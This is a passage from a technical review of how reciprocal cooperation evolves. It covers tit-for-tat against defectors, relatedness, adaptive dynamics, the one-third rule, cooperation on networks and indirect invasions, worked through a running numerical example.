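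Solving the condition for r shows that the required relatedness falls quickly as the response ρ increases. In the running example, it is 0.24 if ρ = 0.1, 0.14 if ρ = 0.2 and 0.04 if ρ = 0.3, and it reaches zero at ρ = 1/3. Above that value, the extra cooperation benefits the actor directly, so it is no longer altruistic.

The length of the game now matters only through ρ, and it has little effect once the game is fairly long. If α − β = 0.3, increasing the expected number of rounds from 10 to 100 raises ρ from 0.27 to 0.297 and lowers the required relatedness from 0.07 to 0.04. For a full tit-for-tat mutant among defectors, the same increase in rounds lowers the required relatedness from 1/21 to 1/201.

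Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, derive the same condition for players who can help by any amount. Their response coefficient, ρ, is the product of the continuation probability w, the chance of remembering the partner's last investment, and the slope of the response to it. With w = 0.9, a player who returns half of the help it remembers but forgets half of the time has ρ = 0.225. Lehmann and Keller suspect that poor memory is one reason direct reciprocity probably matters little outside humans. They also find that selection raises the first investment and strengthens responses under the same condition. Both changes therefore require either some existing tendency to respond or enough relatedness.

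### Why relatedness and responses don't simply add up

In *Pathways to social evolution*, Van Cleve and Akçay (2014) examine how relatedness, reciprocity and synergy combine. They model pairs of individuals, each of which inherits a preference for cooperating or defecting. With probability ρ, an individual copies its partner's last move instead of following this preference. The game has very many rounds and no discounting.

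If cooperators and defectors have the same ρ, the model gives b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ), even though its mutants switch from preferring defection to preferring cooperation in one step. The formula holds because payoffs are additive when everyone responds equally. With b = 3, c = 1 and ρ = 0.3, a cooperator paired with a defector earns −0.08 per round and the defector earns 2.08. These payoffs sum to 2, which is what each cooperator earns when two are paired, so there is no synergy. The synergy of 18 between tit-for-tat players arises because tit-for-tat and always defect respond differently. If only the cooperators in this model respond, with ρ = 0.9, a rare cooperator needs relatedness above 1/21, the same threshold as for a tit-for-tat player in a game with ten expected rounds.

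The product rρ appears because an actor's relatives also respond, which lowers their own payoffs. In 2011 Queller proposed an expanded Hamilton's rule with separate terms for kinship and for responses. Van Cleve and Akçay show that, without synergy, this rule amounts to b/c > 1/(r + ρ), which is correct only if relatives don't respond. The error is small when r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, where the rule gives a threshold of 2.5 instead of 2.575. When r and ρ are both 0.5, it gives 1 instead of 1.25 and so predicts more cooperation than selection would favour.

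The biologists Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli proposed another simplification, which measures how much more cooperation cooperators receive than defectors do, whether through kinship or through responses. According to Van Cleve and Akçay, this leads to b/c > (1 + ρ)/(r + ρ). With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the required ratio is 3.25, so cooperation would wrongly appear to fail in the running example. The measure includes how responses change the cooperation a player receives but not how they change the player's own behaviour, as when a defector copies a cooperative partner and so loses c by cooperating.

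In groups, an actor's relatives can also prompt other members to help the actor. If r and ρ are both 0.1, the benefit to the partner in a pair must be 5.05 times the cost, but in a group of ten, the total benefit to the other nine need only be 3.9 times the cost. These figures assume small steps, because the average r is not enough to predict whether a full reciprocator will spread in a group. They also use a value of r that Van Cleve and Akçay have already adjusted for competition among relatives.

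Van Cleve and Akçay then add a bonus that both players receive in every round in which both cooperate. The advantage of cooperating now depends on how common cooperators are. A rare cooperator gets the bonus with relatives who also cooperate and, if players respond to each other, with defectors who copy it. When b = 2.5, c = 1, r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, cooperation just fails to spread without the bonus, and a bonus of about 0.09 per round is enough to make it spread.

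So far ρ has been fixed, but it depends on inherited traits that can evolve, such as hormone levels or concern for others. The break-even response, at which slightly more cooperation brings neither gain nor loss, is ρ = (c − rb)/(b − rc). In the running example this is 0.33 without relatedness and 0.24 with r = 0.1. Van Cleve and Akçay find that cooperation settles at a stable level only if players respond more strongly than break-even when cooperation is below that level and more weakly when it is above.

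### Where small steps lead without relatives

Adaptive dynamics models evolution as a long series of small steps. It assumes that nearly everyone plays the same strategy and that mutants differ from it only slightly. The population then moves in the direction that most increases a mutant's payoff against the residents.

LaPorte and Nowak (2023) explain in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* that, for reactive strategies and unrelated partners, α and β both rise if α − β is above c/b and both fall if it is below. The condition α − β > c/b is equivalent to ρb > c in an infinitely repeated game, where w is effectively 1. A population never crosses this threshold. It ends either at full defection or at a generous form of tit-for-tat that always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives defection.

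When b/c = 3 and relatedness is zero, small steps lead to more cooperation if the starting strategy has α − β above 0.33, which is true of 22% of all reactive strategies. Relatedness of 0.1 lowers this threshold to 0.24 and raises the share to 29%. Starting from always defect, small steps cannot increase cooperation until relatedness reaches c/b.

Memory-one strategies also take into account the player's own last move, so they have four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, Philip LaPorte, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak studied them in an endless game between unrelated players, with a benefit ten times the cost. They calculated where evolution leads from each of 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies:

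| Where evolution ends | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary, where at least one probability is 0 or 1 | 2,964 | 45% |
| Interior resting points | 387 | 6% |

At the interior resting points, residents play "equalizer" strategies, which give the partner the same payoff whatever it does, so mutants neither gain nor lose. Even with such a favourable ratio of benefit to cost, fewer than a third of the starting points lead to full cooperation. At half of the starting points, all four probabilities initially fall.

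LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak attribute part of this pattern to a symmetry. Reversing the sign of every payoff makes evolution run backwards. In the donation game, adding a constant to the reversed payoffs and swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" restores the original game. Every evolutionary path therefore has a mirror image that runs in the opposite direction, with cooperation and defection exchanged. The symmetry requires the payoffs of a single round to be additive.

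Small steps also make cooperation easier to maintain. A strategy that sustains mutual cooperation may be vulnerable to a very different mutant but safe from all similar ones. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak find that a larger set of cooperative strategies resists nearby mutants than resists every memory-one mutant. So if mutations are small, reciprocity is harder to start among defectors, but more forms of it can last.

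### What individuals appear to maximise

We can also see the difference between small and large steps by asking what goal evolved individuals seem to pursue. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) ask whether individuals with an uninvadable strategy behave as if they were maximising some quantity. A strategy is uninvadable if every mutant strategy eventually dies out. They consider a population of many groups linked by migration, where individuals in a group may interact over many moves.

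In general, Lehmann and colleagues find no simple quantity of this kind, because a mutant's success depends on how its descendants fare over many generations. But if selection is weak, relatedness calculated as if there were no selection captures these effects. Individuals then behave as if they combined three motives: increasing their own payoff, increasing the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and doing better than their neighbours. Lehmann and colleagues call the second motive Kantian morality, after Kant's principle of acting as one would want everyone to act.

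The Kantian motive matters for tit-for-tat. If we ignore rivalry, an altruist among defectors who values the partner's payoff at r times its own compares 0 from defecting with −1 + 3r from tit-for-tat, and switches if r is above 1/3. A partly Kantian individual gives weight 1 − r to its payoff against the actual partner and weight r to the payoff it would get if the partner made the same choice. It compares 0 with −(1 − r) + 20r and switches if r is above 1/21, which is the correct condition for a full tit-for-tat mutant.

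The two goals give the same answer for small steps. The altruist values using tit-for-tat with a small probability x at −x + 3rx, and the partly Kantian individual values it at −x + 3rx + 18rx². The last term is negligible when x is small, so Hamilton's rule for single acts describes the direction of gradual change. The Kantian calculation also works for large changes in strategy.

This agrees with Alger and Weibull's *A generalization of Hamilton's rules* (2012), in which selection acts on rules of behaviour instead of single actions. Alger and Weibull find more cooperation than Hamilton's rule for actions predicts when one player's cooperation makes the other's more worthwhile, and less when it makes the other's less worthwhile.

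### How large are real mutations?

In the running example, the required relatedness is 1/3 or 1/21 depending on the size of the mutation, so which value applies is partly a biological question. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, argue that full reciprocity could arise in one step. They argue that returning exactly what one receives is such a simple rule that mutation should produce it far more often than most other strategies. The rule is extremely unlikely to appear in computer models that build responses from continuously varying numbers, but André and Day regard this as an artefact of the models. In their own simulations, 89% of mutations were small, 10% were completely random and 1% introduced full reciprocity directly. Full reciprocity quickly took over once it appeared.

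A study that André coauthored nine years later points the other way. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated pairs of robots that foraged for food and sometimes got stuck. Each robot was controlled by an artificial neural network and could free its partner, but doing so took time away from foraging. The robots had a record of how often their partner had helped them, yet reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten populations of unrelated pairs over 2,000 generations.

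The robots were capable of reciprocity, since André and Nolfi bred efficient reciprocators by artificial selection. When they added about one of these per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. The obstacle was the number of mutations required. Even the closest of 62 reciprocating designs selected for similarity to a selfish robot differed from it in 15 places. Robots with only some of the changes did badly. Some focused so much on their partners that they neglected to forage, and others collided with their partners and could not get away.

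Reciprocity also failed to evolve in another experiment, where robots met related partners (copies of themselves) half of the time for 1,000 generations and then only random partners for another 1,000. It failed because nothing favoured help that depended on the partner's past behaviour. This is evidence against Axelrod and Hamilton's suggestion that reciprocity could evolve from help among kin, though the experiment tested only one kind of robot and task.

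Other simulations also show that assumptions about mutation affect the outcome. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) tested reasonable alternatives to the usual assumption that all mutations between strategies are equally likely, and found that they led to less cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where players can cooperate by any amount, the outcome ranged from a stable mixture that included cooperators to a complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how widely mutants varied.

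Large mutations can greatly help cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) drew mutants from the whole range of memory-one strategies. In populations of 1,000 under strong selection, with 0.5% to 5% of individuals mutating per generation, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time, even when the cost was 95% of the benefit. With much lower mutation rates, populations defected for long periods until mutants similar to tit-for-tat arose and invaded in clusters.

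Large steps are plausible for people, who can learn or imitate a complete strategy. The small-step condition seems more relevant to animals whose reciprocity depends on several new abilities. Reciprocity may still evolve in such animals without r > c/b if they already respond to one another for some other reason. André and Nolfi suggest that reciprocity is more likely where a little cooperation first evolves out of self-interest or kinship and is more beneficial when others cooperate too, as in joint tasks. Individuals then benefit directly from matching their partners' efforts, and selection can strengthen this response in small steps.

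## Finite populations without relatives

Among unrelated partners, selection in the running example favours tit-for-tat only when it exceeds the barrier of 1/18 of the population. But in a finite population, chance can carry a mutant's descendants past that barrier. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) showed that a single tit-for-tat mutant can therefore be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. Their result assumes weak selection in the small-influence sense, where δ is small but the mutant plays full tit-for-tat.

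### The one-third rule

Nowak and colleagues use the Moran process, which models a population of constant size N. Every individual is equally likely to play with every other. At each step, one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces someone at random. Eventually the mutant's descendants either die out or replace everyone else. In the running example, with N = 100 and δ = 0.001, a tit-for-tat mutant takes over with probability 1.24%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a similar figure, 1.3%, for one tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors in a game where players occasionally make mistakes.

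If p is the frequency of tit-for-tat and players are paired at random, tit-for-tat players earn 18p − 1 more than defectors. Because this difference is linear in p, its average over the mutant's history depends only on the average frequency at which selection acts.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, calculate that average frequency. When δ is small, the number of mutants changes almost as it would without selection, so the calculation can treat the mutant as neutral. Starting from one mutant, the population spends N/j steps on average with exactly j mutants. In each of these steps, the number of mutants changes with probability 2j(N − j)/N². Otherwise, the offspring replaces an individual of its own type. Multiplying N/j by this probability gives the expected number of changes that start from j mutants, which is 2(N − j)/N, or 2(1 − p). This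 is almost 2 when mutants are very rare, 1 when they make up half of the population and close to 0 when they have nearly taken over. With these weights, the average frequency is 1/3.

Under the one-third rule, a mutant strategy in a large population under weak selection is more likely than a neutral one to take over if it earns more than the resident strategy when its frequency is 1/3. Tit-for-tat meets this condition against always defect if the barrier, the frequency above which tit-for-tat earns more, is below 1/3. At a tit-for-tat frequency of p = 1/3, tit-for-tat earns 5 more than always defect, so selection on balance helps it.

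We can also find the size of the advantage. Without selection, the expected number of mutants stays at 1, which is why a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. With selection, each change in the number of mutants adds, on average, half of δ times the payoff difference. Adding this up along the path gives

N × fixation probability ≈ 1 + (δN/2) × (payoff difference at p = 1/3).

With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25, close to the exact value of 1.24.

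For any b, c and T, tit-for-tat's payoff advantage is pd − c, where d is the synergy (b − c)(T − 1). It is positive at p = 1/3 if

T > (b + 2c)/(b − c), or equivalently b/c > (3 − 2w)/w.

In the running example, the game must last more than 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 1.5 for tit-for-tat to resist defectors once it is common. Very small populations need longer games, because helping one other individual means helping a large share of one's competitors. The minimum is 3.25 rounds with ten individuals, 5.5 with four and 8.5 with three. With two individuals, tit-for-tat never has an advantage.

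Hamilton's rule with r = 0 reduces to −c > 0, which is never true. The one-third rule can give a different answer because it includes a third of the synergy. One-round cooperation has no synergy, so a cooperator is always less likely than a neutral mutant to take over a well-mixed population. A mutant that differs only slightly from the defectors also gains little from synergy. If a mutant uses tit-for-tat with probability x and otherwise defects, its payoff advantage in the running example is 18x²p − x. At p = 1/3, this is positive only if x > 1/6. A small δ is therefore not enough; the mutant must also differ substantially from the defectors.

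The rule holds well beyond the Moran process. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret with extending it to a very large class of population models, roughly those in which no individual produces a sizeable share of the next generation. It requires payoffs that change linearly with frequency, and *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) cites violations where they do not. It also depends on constant population size. In the simulations of *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), stronger selection could help a mutant in a growing population even when the barrier was above 1/3. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that the rule may also fail when population size fluctuates.

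### Why very large populations are different

Selection still opposes tit-for-tat while it is rare. Nowak and colleagues therefore count a resident strategy as evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and is less likely than a neutral mutant to take over. In the running example, always defect meets the first condition but not the second. Most tit-for-tat lineages die out while rare, but selection favors the few that become common enough, and this raises tit-for-tat's overall chance of taking over above that of a neutral mutant.

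How often this happens depends on population size. With δ = 0.001, the running example gives:

| Population size | Fixation probability relative to a neutral mutant |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 200,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | less than one ten-billionth |

In small populations, chance outweighs the effect of the game. In large ones, the barrier is only 1/18 of the population, but that is thousands of individuals, and selection opposes the mutant's descendants until they reach that number. Nowak and colleagues find that tit-for-tat also has the best prospects at intermediate population sizes under other payoffs.

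Even in the best case, only about one tit-for-tat mutant in 1,900 takes over the population of 10,000. If one birth in a million produces such a mutant, one that will take over arises about every 190,000 generations on average, compared with every million generations for a neutral mutation that occurs equally often.

The table also shows why the one-third rule depends on the order of limits, which Sample and Allen (2016) examine in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*. Taking δ to zero with N fixed, and then making N large, gives the one-third rule. If N instead becomes large first, with δ fixed, a mutant that is at a disadvantage when rare has almost no chance of taking over, even if δ is then made small. With this order of limits, tit-for-tat is never more likely than a neutral mutant to take over, however long the game.

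Ohtsuki and colleagues derive the one-third rule for δN far below 1, where δ is the strength of selection and N is the population size. Real populations can have a larger δN. As δN grows, a mutant needs an ever lower barrier to have an advantage, and a barrier above 1/3 is never low enough. In the running example, the barrier is so low that tit-for-tat keeps its advantage until δN is about 100. If the game lasts only three rounds, the barrier is 1/4 and tit-for-tat loses its advantage at a δN of about 6.6. With δ = 0.001, that is a population of about 6,600, which many species exceed.

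### Which strategy is more common in the long run

Suppose mutation keeps producing both strategies, but so rarely that each mutant's descendants die out or take over before the next mutant appears. The population then alternates between long periods when everyone always defects and long periods when everyone plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat is more common in the long run if it replaces always defect more easily than always defect replaces it.

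In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, tit-for-tat is more common than always defect in the long run if it earns more when the two strategies are equally common. In the running example, this takes more than two rounds, whereas tit-for-tat needs more than 2.5 to be likelier than a neutral mutant to replace always defect. With 2.2 rounds, each strategy is less likely than a neutral mutant to replace the other, but tit-for-tat is more likely to do so than always defect, so it is more common. Sample and Allen find that this comparison, unlike the one-third rule, does not depend on the order of limits. The advantage can still take an extremely long time to matter. In the table's population of a million, with one tit-for-tat mutant per million births, tit-for-tat would first replace always defect after around 20 quadrillion generations.

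The same comparison extends to populations in which individuals interact and compete mainly with their neighbours. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, prove that, for a wide range of structures, a single number σ captures the effect of population structure under weak selection. It measures how much encounters between players of the same type count relative to encounters between different types. In the repeated donation game, tit-for-tat is more common than always defect if

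σ(b − c)T > b + c.

The left-hand side is what a tit-for-tat player earns with another tit-for-tat player, weighted by σ. The right-hand side combines what a defector gains from a tit-for-tat player with what the tit-for-tat player loses. In a large well-mixed population, σ = 1, so the condition in the running example is again T > 2.

On a network where everyone has k neighbours, σ depends on how individuals replace one another. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with fitter neighbours more likely to succeed. This rule gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). With four neighbours, σ is 5/3 and the running example requires 1.2 rounds; with ten, σ is 11/9 and it requires 1.64. As k increases, σ approaches 1 and the network behaves more like a well-mixed population.

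For a single round, T = 1 and the condition becomes (k + 1)(b − c) > (k − 1)(b + c), which simplifies to b/c > k. This well-known rule for unconditional cooperation on networks looks like Hamilton's rule with 1/k in place of r. The resemblance carries over to repeated games. Putting r = 1/k and p = 1/2 into the earlier condition for tit-for-tat among related pairs, rb − c + [r + (1 − r)p]d > 0, gives exactly the σ condition for death-birth updating. The network therefore acts like relatedness of 1/k in a population where half of the individuals play tit-for-tat. The value 1/k is only an equivalent relatedness, because it also includes the effect of competition between neighbours.

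Since σ does not depend on the payoffs, we can calculate it from the simplest game, one-round cooperation, and then use it for tit-for-tat. However, McAvoy and Wakeley (2022) point out in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* that σ does depend on the mutation rate. They give a general method for calculating σ and show that changing the mutation rate can reverse which trait selection favours. They also find that a single σ is not enough if each cooperator divides a fixed benefit among its neighbours and some individuals have more neighbours than others.

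### Tit-for-tat on networks

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, work out several tests of success for tit-for-tat on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They assume weak selection and a large population, and they approximate the arrangement of strategies by tracking pairs of neighbours. Besides death-birth updating, they consider birth-death updating, in which an individual reproduces with a probability that depends on its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. For the running example's b = 3 and c = 1, their conditions require more than the following numbers of rounds:

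| Test | Well-mixed | Birth-death, 4 neighbours | Birth-death, 10 neighbours | Death-birth, 4 neighbours | Death-birth, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists rare defectors | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| More common in the long run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.64 |
| Takes over more often than a neutral mutant | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.87 |
| Has the advantage at every frequency | never | 3 | 6 | 1.4 | 4.18 |

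Death-birth updating makes every test easier to pass, especially when individuals have few neighbours. Birth-death updating makes it easier for tit-for-tat to replace always defect but harder for it to resist defectors. Ohtsuki and Nowak explain that birth-death updating favours whichever strategy does better when both are equally common. That strategy is tit-for-tat in games of more than two rounds and always defect in shorter games.

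Under birth-death updating, a neighbour that receives help becomes more likely to reproduce and may then replace the individual that helped it. Under death-birth updating, individuals compete for places next to them, often against others two steps away, so helping a neighbour is less likely to strengthen a direct rival. This difference determines whether weak selection can favour one-round cooperation. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, find that it never does under birth-death updating, however the cooperators are arranged, but can under death-birth updating.

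Ohtsuki and Nowak also find that pairwise comparison, where an individual may copy a random neighbour after comparing payoffs, gives the same conditions as birth-death updating. Under another rule, individuals either keep their own strategy or imitate a neighbour, favouring strategies with higher payoffs. Like death-birth updating, this rule makes every test easier to pass than in a well-mixed population.

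The last row of the table marks a larger change than the one-third rule does, because if tit-for-tat has the advantage at every frequency, it no longer faces a barrier. It can then invade in the strict sense, once the rare mutants have formed their typical clusters. In the running example with ten expected rounds, this happens if individuals have fewer than 18 neighbours under birth-death updating, or fewer than 22 under death-birth updating. Mayuko Nakamaru and colleagues, who did not assume weak selection, had earlier found that tit-for-tat could also invade defectors on lattices, which suggests that the effect of a network doesn't depend on a very small δ.

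Mistakes limit how many partners a reciprocator can have. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider an endless game in which tit-for-tat players make more mistakes as they deal with more partners. In one of their cases, a player with ten neighbours chooses the wrong move a quarter of the time. To beat a neutral mutant under death-birth updating, tit-for-tat then needs a benefit 2.79 times the cost, so the running example's ratio of 3 is just enough. Under birth-death updating it needs 3.73. With 100 neighbours, the required ratios rise to 23.5 and 30.7.

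### Neighbours as relatives

Unlike the results for well-mixed populations, those for networks arguably involve relatedness. Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, point out that offspring on a network settle next to their parents, so neighbours are more likely than random individuals to share recent ancestors. On this view, cooperation on networks evolves through limited dispersal, a known source of relatedness, rather than a new mechanism.

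Lehmann and colleagues support this reading with a calculation for one-round helping. They add up the effects of helping on everyone's fitness, including the extra competition it creates, and weight each effect by relatedness. For a large network, this gives b/c > k under death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 under imitation, the same rules researchers had obtained by tracking pairs of neighbours. It also gives exact corrections for smaller populations. For example, with 100 individuals and four neighbours each, death-birth updating requires b/c to exceed about 4.26 instead of 4. In a well-mixed population, relatedness is zero and selection always opposes costly help.

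This is convincing for one-round cooperation, but tit-for-tat's payoffs are not additive. The reading notes *weak selection* (2010) summarise a reply by Arne Traulsen, who accepts that inclusive-fitness methods can find fixation probabilities in finite populations. He objects that they typically cover games in which the fitness difference between strategies is constant, whereas the one-third rule comes from non-additive games and a different definition of weak selection. *Inclusive and personal fitness in synergistic evolutionary games on graphs* (2013) identifies a related difficulty. Linear models need only the associations between pairs of individuals, but models with synergy also need associations among three, which are harder to find and interpret.

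Tarnita and colleagues show that synergy does not affect σ, so the relatedness calculation for one-round helping is enough to determine which strategy is more common in the long run. It is not enough to determine whether tit-for-tat beats a neutral mutant. Under birth-death updating, a large network has the same σ as a well-mixed population, and tit-for-tat becomes the more common strategy above two rounds in both. But a single tit-for-tat mutant beats a neutral one above 2.2 rounds on a network where each individual has four neighbours, and above 2.5 rounds in the well-mixed population.

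## When any strategy can arise

The condition r > 1/21 applies only to competition between tit-for-tat and always defect. Mutation can produce many other strategies, and some of them can undo the cooperation tit-for-tat has established, so a two-strategy condition shows whether cooperation can start but not whether it will last.

### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Suppose everyone in the running example plays tit-for-tat and partners are unrelated. Unconditional cooperators who arise do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players, so their share of the population rises and falls by chance.

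The two strategies differ only in how they treat defectors. A defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player but 30 from an unconditional cooperator, who cooperates in all ten rounds. If a fraction q of the population always cooperates and the rest plays tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns 3 + 27q, which exceeds the residents' 20 when q is above 17/27, or 63%. In a population of 100, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have about a 1 in 63 chance of reaching this share by chance alone.

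Longer games do little to keep defectors out. The share at which defectors can enter is 1 − c/(bw). This stays below 1 − c/b, which is 67% in the example, however long the game is.

Defectors who enter don't always take over. An unconditional cooperator loses 10 when paired with a defector, but a tit-for-tat player loses only 1, so tit-for-tat gains on unconditional cooperation as defectors spread. The payoffs imply that, when defectors are present, tit-for-tat grows if its share is above 1/18, however the rest of the population divides between the other two strategies. This is the same barrier as in a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors. If unconditional cooperators have drifted to 80%, defectors multiply for a while, but tit-for-tat then recovers and the defectors disappear. Past 94%, too few tit-for-tat players remain to stop defectors from taking over.

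*Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* calls this an indirect invasion, in which a mutant with no advantage of its own drifts into the population and creates an advantage for a second mutant. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same example and adds one that leads from defection to cooperation. The first mutant is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it never cooperates, so it can drift in, but it will cooperate with a partner that cooperates first. In the running example, an ordinary tit-for-tat player and a suspicious one take turns cooperating, which earns the ordinary one about 8.9. Tit-for-tat can therefore invade without any relatedness once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10% of the population.

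Such routes always exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that every equilibrium, however sophisticated its strategies, then has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give another mutant an advantage. But the theorem does not determine how long an equilibrium lasts. *In and Out of Equilibrium*, an earlier version of the work, notes that the routes lead towards both more and less cooperation, and that the mutations they require could be rare among all possible mutations.

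Models with only a few strategies can therefore mislead. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulate populations of 20 with the running example's payoffs plus 1 per round. They find more cooperation in a model with only tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect than in a model with every deterministic response to the partner's last move. The difference is modest, but the bias is easy to see when selection is very weak, because all three strategies are then about equally common. About two thirds of the population is cooperative only because the modeller chose two cooperative strategies and one uncooperative one.

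### A little assortment and many rounds

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, Matthijs van Veelen, Julián García, David Rand and Martin Nowak model evolution with an unlimited set of strategies, any of which can arise by mutation. Each strategy is a finite automaton with one or more internal states. The current state determines whether the player cooperates, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, while automata with more states can count rounds or respond to longer sequences of moves.

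Repetition alone produced little cooperation in this model. The population kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. Van Veelen and colleagues trace this to indirect invasions, which eventually remove every equilibrium strategy.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar simulation. Every individual starts as a one-state automaton that always defects. In each generation, individuals play in random pairs and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. A mutation adds or deletes a state, changes the move played in a state, or changes a transition between states. Cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed in populations of 512 and 1,024, with four expected rounds per game and a mutation probability of one in 10,000.

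The mutation scheme may itself favour the collapse. A single change to tit-for-tat's move after a defection turns it into an unconditional cooperator, but a one-state defector must gain both a second state and a rule that leads to it before it can respond to cooperation. The mutation rate also matters. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that intermediate rates support cooperation where it would otherwise be unlikely, because the resulting mix of strategies destabilises defection while cooperative equilibria remain stable. This is consistent with Nowak's 2026 simulations, in which cooperation prevailed when 0.5% to 5% of individuals mutated per generation.

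Assortment, the tendency to meet one's own type, also changes the outcome. Suppose again that a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population. With the three simplest strategies, the running example has three regions:

| Relatedness | Rare tit-for-tat players among defectors | Rare defectors among unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/21 | Fail | Invade |
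| Between 1/21 and 1/3 | Invade | Invade |
| Above 1/3 | Invade | Fail |

The middle region widens as the continuation probability increases, because tit-for-tat can invade at lower relatedness in longer games. With a single round, both boundaries are at 1/3 and the region does not exist.

Cooperation can still break down in the middle region, but it recovers more easily. Unconditional cooperators must drift to 63% before defectors can enter when partners are unrelated, 71% when r = 0.1, and 81% when r = 0.2. More importantly, relatedness removes the barrier of 1/18, so tit-for-tat spreads whenever defectors are present, even if drift has made it very rare. If it has died out, the next tit-for-tat mutant has an advantage from the start, whereas among unrelated partners it would need luck or the help of another mutant.

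This helps explain why a little assortment raises cooperation so much in the model of van Veelen and colleagues. In *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a Max Planck Society release about the work, García's recipe for human cooperation is "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

### When relatedness is high

Above r = 1/3, unconditional cooperators resist defectors without retaliating, so cooperation no longer depends on reciprocity to survive. Players rarely need tit-for-tat's response to defection, so selection does little to preserve it and drift can erode it.

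Repetition can even reduce cooperation at this point. According to the Max Planck Society release, reciprocity can protect defection against cooperators much as it protects cooperation against defectors. Suppose residents defect in the first round, then cooperate with partners who also defected and always defect against those who cooperated. Two residents earn 18, since they lose only the first round's gain of 2. A mutant that cooperates from the start earns 20 with a fellow mutant, but with a resident it loses 1 and earns nothing afterwards. It can invade only if 20r − (1 − r) > 18, so relatedness r must exceed 19/21, or about 0.90. In a one-round game, relatedness above 1/3 would be enough for cooperation to replace defection.

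Residents could waste many more rounds in this way. If they defect for ten rounds before cooperating, they earn only about 7, yet a mutant that cooperates from the start still needs relatedness above 0.38. So even when Hamilton's rule holds for a single act, selection in a repeated game does not necessarily lead to full cooperation.

### When players know the last round

If players know which round is the last, they do better by defecting in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no reward, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

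Suppose the game lasts exactly ten rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1. A mutant that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 21 from a tit-for-tat player, which is 1 more than tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Once this mutant is common, another that defects from the ninth round on has the same advantage over it. If partners are unrelated, a series of such mutants can eliminate cooperation.

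Relatedness can prevent the first step only if it is high. The last-round defector gains 1 with a tit-for-tat partner and loses 2 with a fellow mutant, because neither mutant cooperates in the tenth round. It can therefore invade if 1 − r > 2r, or r < 1/3. The last round is effectively a one-round game, so the one-round form of Hamilton's rule determines whether players cooperate in it, however many rounds came before.

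Lower relatedness does not preserve cooperation in the last round, but it can prevent cooperation from collapsing completely. With r = 0.1, tit-for-tat can invade again once the residents cooperate only in the first five rounds. Residents then earn 10, while a tit-for-tat mutant earns 9 with a resident and 20 with another mutant, or 10.1 on average.

Defecting at the right moment also requires counting rounds. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that an automaton with too few states may be unable to recognise the last round, so strategies other than always defect can be equilibria. A known ending therefore threatens cooperation more when players can both learn the length of the game and keep track of the rounds played.

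### What mistakes change

Mistakes harm tit-for-tat players because they retaliate against each other. If one of them defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns defecting until the game ends or someone makes another mistake. In the running example, if each intended move goes wrong 1% of the time, two tit-for-tat players earn 18.3 each instead of 20. In an endless game with rare mistakes, they cooperate only half the time.

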